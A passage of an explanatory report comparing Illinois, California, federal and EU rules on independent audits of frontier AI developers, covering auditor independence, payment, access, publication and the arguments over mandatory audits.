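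The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only if they report to certain recipients, including state and federal authorities and some managers and colleagues with the power to act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. Outside auditors are not among the protected recipients, so an engineer who tells the auditor that a test log is missing might have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. This looks like a significant gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

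### California's rules for auditors

California has passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the IVO depends on that company for its operations or management, and whether the IVO is free to reach its own conclusions.

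The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and it doesn't require IVOs to publish their assessments. IVOs must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence. These reports could reveal that an IVO had become dependent on one developer, but not what the IVO had found in assessing that developer.

Developers may still want an assessment because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have shielded developers from such lawsuits if they met an approved body's standards, as AI Frontiers describes. The final law is better in this respect, because a shield would have given developers a very strong incentive to seek a lenient IVO. Some of that incentive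 remains, since a favourable audit can still help a developer's defence.

Connecticut has a reasonable claim to have been first, although the California bill's sponsor called his bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut enacted a pilot that spring under which its consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would also help companies in court but not fully protect them.

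AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An ordinary test of how well a model can hack is probably not covered, but a review of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework might be.

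*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) has the most detailed independence rules of the American laws. Auditors can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but they can accept reasonable pay for the audit. They can't audit their own work. Someone who had material responsibility for a system at the developer can't help audit it until 12 months after leaving that job.

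The rule on moving from auditor to developer is weaker. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

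Registered auditors have to disclose the limitations of each audit, including gaps in the access they received, in a report that goes only to the company. The public can see the register and report misconduct. The state can remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules are exempt from many of these requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

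To join California's register, an auditor submits its contact details, qualifications and procedures and pays a fee. Registration doesn't prove competence, and the register must state that California does not endorse anyone on it. The register opens a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin, so developers can't use it to choose auditors for those.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

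The FRONTIER Act would extend the IVO model to the whole country. The bipartisan bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk, according to AI Frontiers. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, which would reduce a developer's control over what the government learns. But developers would typically still choose and pay the IVOs.

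The bill does not appear to have advanced beyond its introduction. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A federal law could replace some of the Illinois requirements, because Illinois allows developers to comply with its Act by following an approved federal law. The federal law would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

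Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, unlike the Illinois law, which will eventually require outside audits.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are weak evidence that the Accord changed anything, because Sam Altman had promised evaluators more access before he signed it.

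### What the laws leave to developers

The table compares the enacted laws and the EU Code on the five points at which a developer can influence an evaluation. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act and the Accord because neither is law.

| | Choice of evaluator | Payment | Access and time | Publication | Shared staff, shares or business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Developer, but the AI Office can appoint its own experts | No separate payer required | Evaluators need adequate access and time | Full report to the AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | Evaluators must be independent |
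| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Developer reports how far outsiders were involved | Not covered |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Developer pays; fee can't depend on results | All materials reasonably necessary; no minimum time | Developer publishes the report with its own redactions | No financial interest between developer and auditor; staff conflicts disclosed |
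| SB 813 (California) | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer may pay market rates; fee can't depend on results | Not covered | IVO reports on its methods and funding, not its findings | State considers conflicts and dependence |
| AB 1405 (California) | Developer | Reasonable pay allowed | Auditor reports gaps in access to the developer | No duty to publish the audit | No relationship that would impair independence; 12-month wait for some former staff |

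The American laws all let the developer choose its evaluator, and none requires anyone else to pay for the evaluation. Illinois bans paying auditors based on their findings, but the ban doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor after a harsh report.

Illinois's law makes a change of auditor easier to notice because the developer has to publish a report every year. Readers could see that the developer had switched auditors after an unfavourable report, but not why. American listed companies have to announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements that preceded it. A similar rule for AI developers would impose little burden.

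The American laws also do little about the timing problem, since none of them requires an outside test before a model's release. An Illinois audit might examine a model months after its release, when the developer may already have replaced it. The EU Code is better on timing, provided developers don't rely too heavily on the exceptions.

There is no good evidence yet that these laws have made evaluations more honest. Nobody has had to complete an Illinois audit, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and California has no registered auditors. SB 53 has been in force longer, but it requires so little about outside evaluation that even perfect compliance would provide little evidence about whether audits work.

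### Arguments about mandatory audits

The main practical argument against these laws is that there is no agreed way to audit an AI developer. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers AB 1405 was "premature" for this reason. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) also opposed an earlier version of the bill.

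The same serious objection applies to the Illinois law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" even though none exist specifically for frontier AI. Two auditors could examine the same developer and reasonably disagree about what counts as a material violation. Developers would then have a reason to hire the more lenient auditor.

But waiting for complete standards could take a very long time. The United States began requiring audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, before the accounting profession formally adopted its generally accepted auditing standards in the late 1940s. Requiring audits gives people experience with them and a reason to agree on rules. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, made a related comparison at the same hearing, arguing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements.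 The Enron scandal shows the limits of that comparison, though most people would not abolish audits because of it.

Developers also worry about leaks, but the Illinois rules on confidentiality and on-site review deal with this fairly well. Cost is a much weaker objection, because an AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest developer covered.

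The shortage of auditors is a more serious concern. Every large developer will need an audit under the Illinois Act each year, on top of any embedded evaluations and pre-release tests, and many of the same people will have to do all three. The first audits come about 18 months after the Act was signed, which leaves little time to train specialists.

Some developers may prefer a mandatory system. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it. A developer that already pays for outside scrutiny has little to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same. Mandatory audits also reduce a disadvantage of the voluntary system, in which a company that chooses a harsh auditor may get bad publicity that a less careful competitor avoids.
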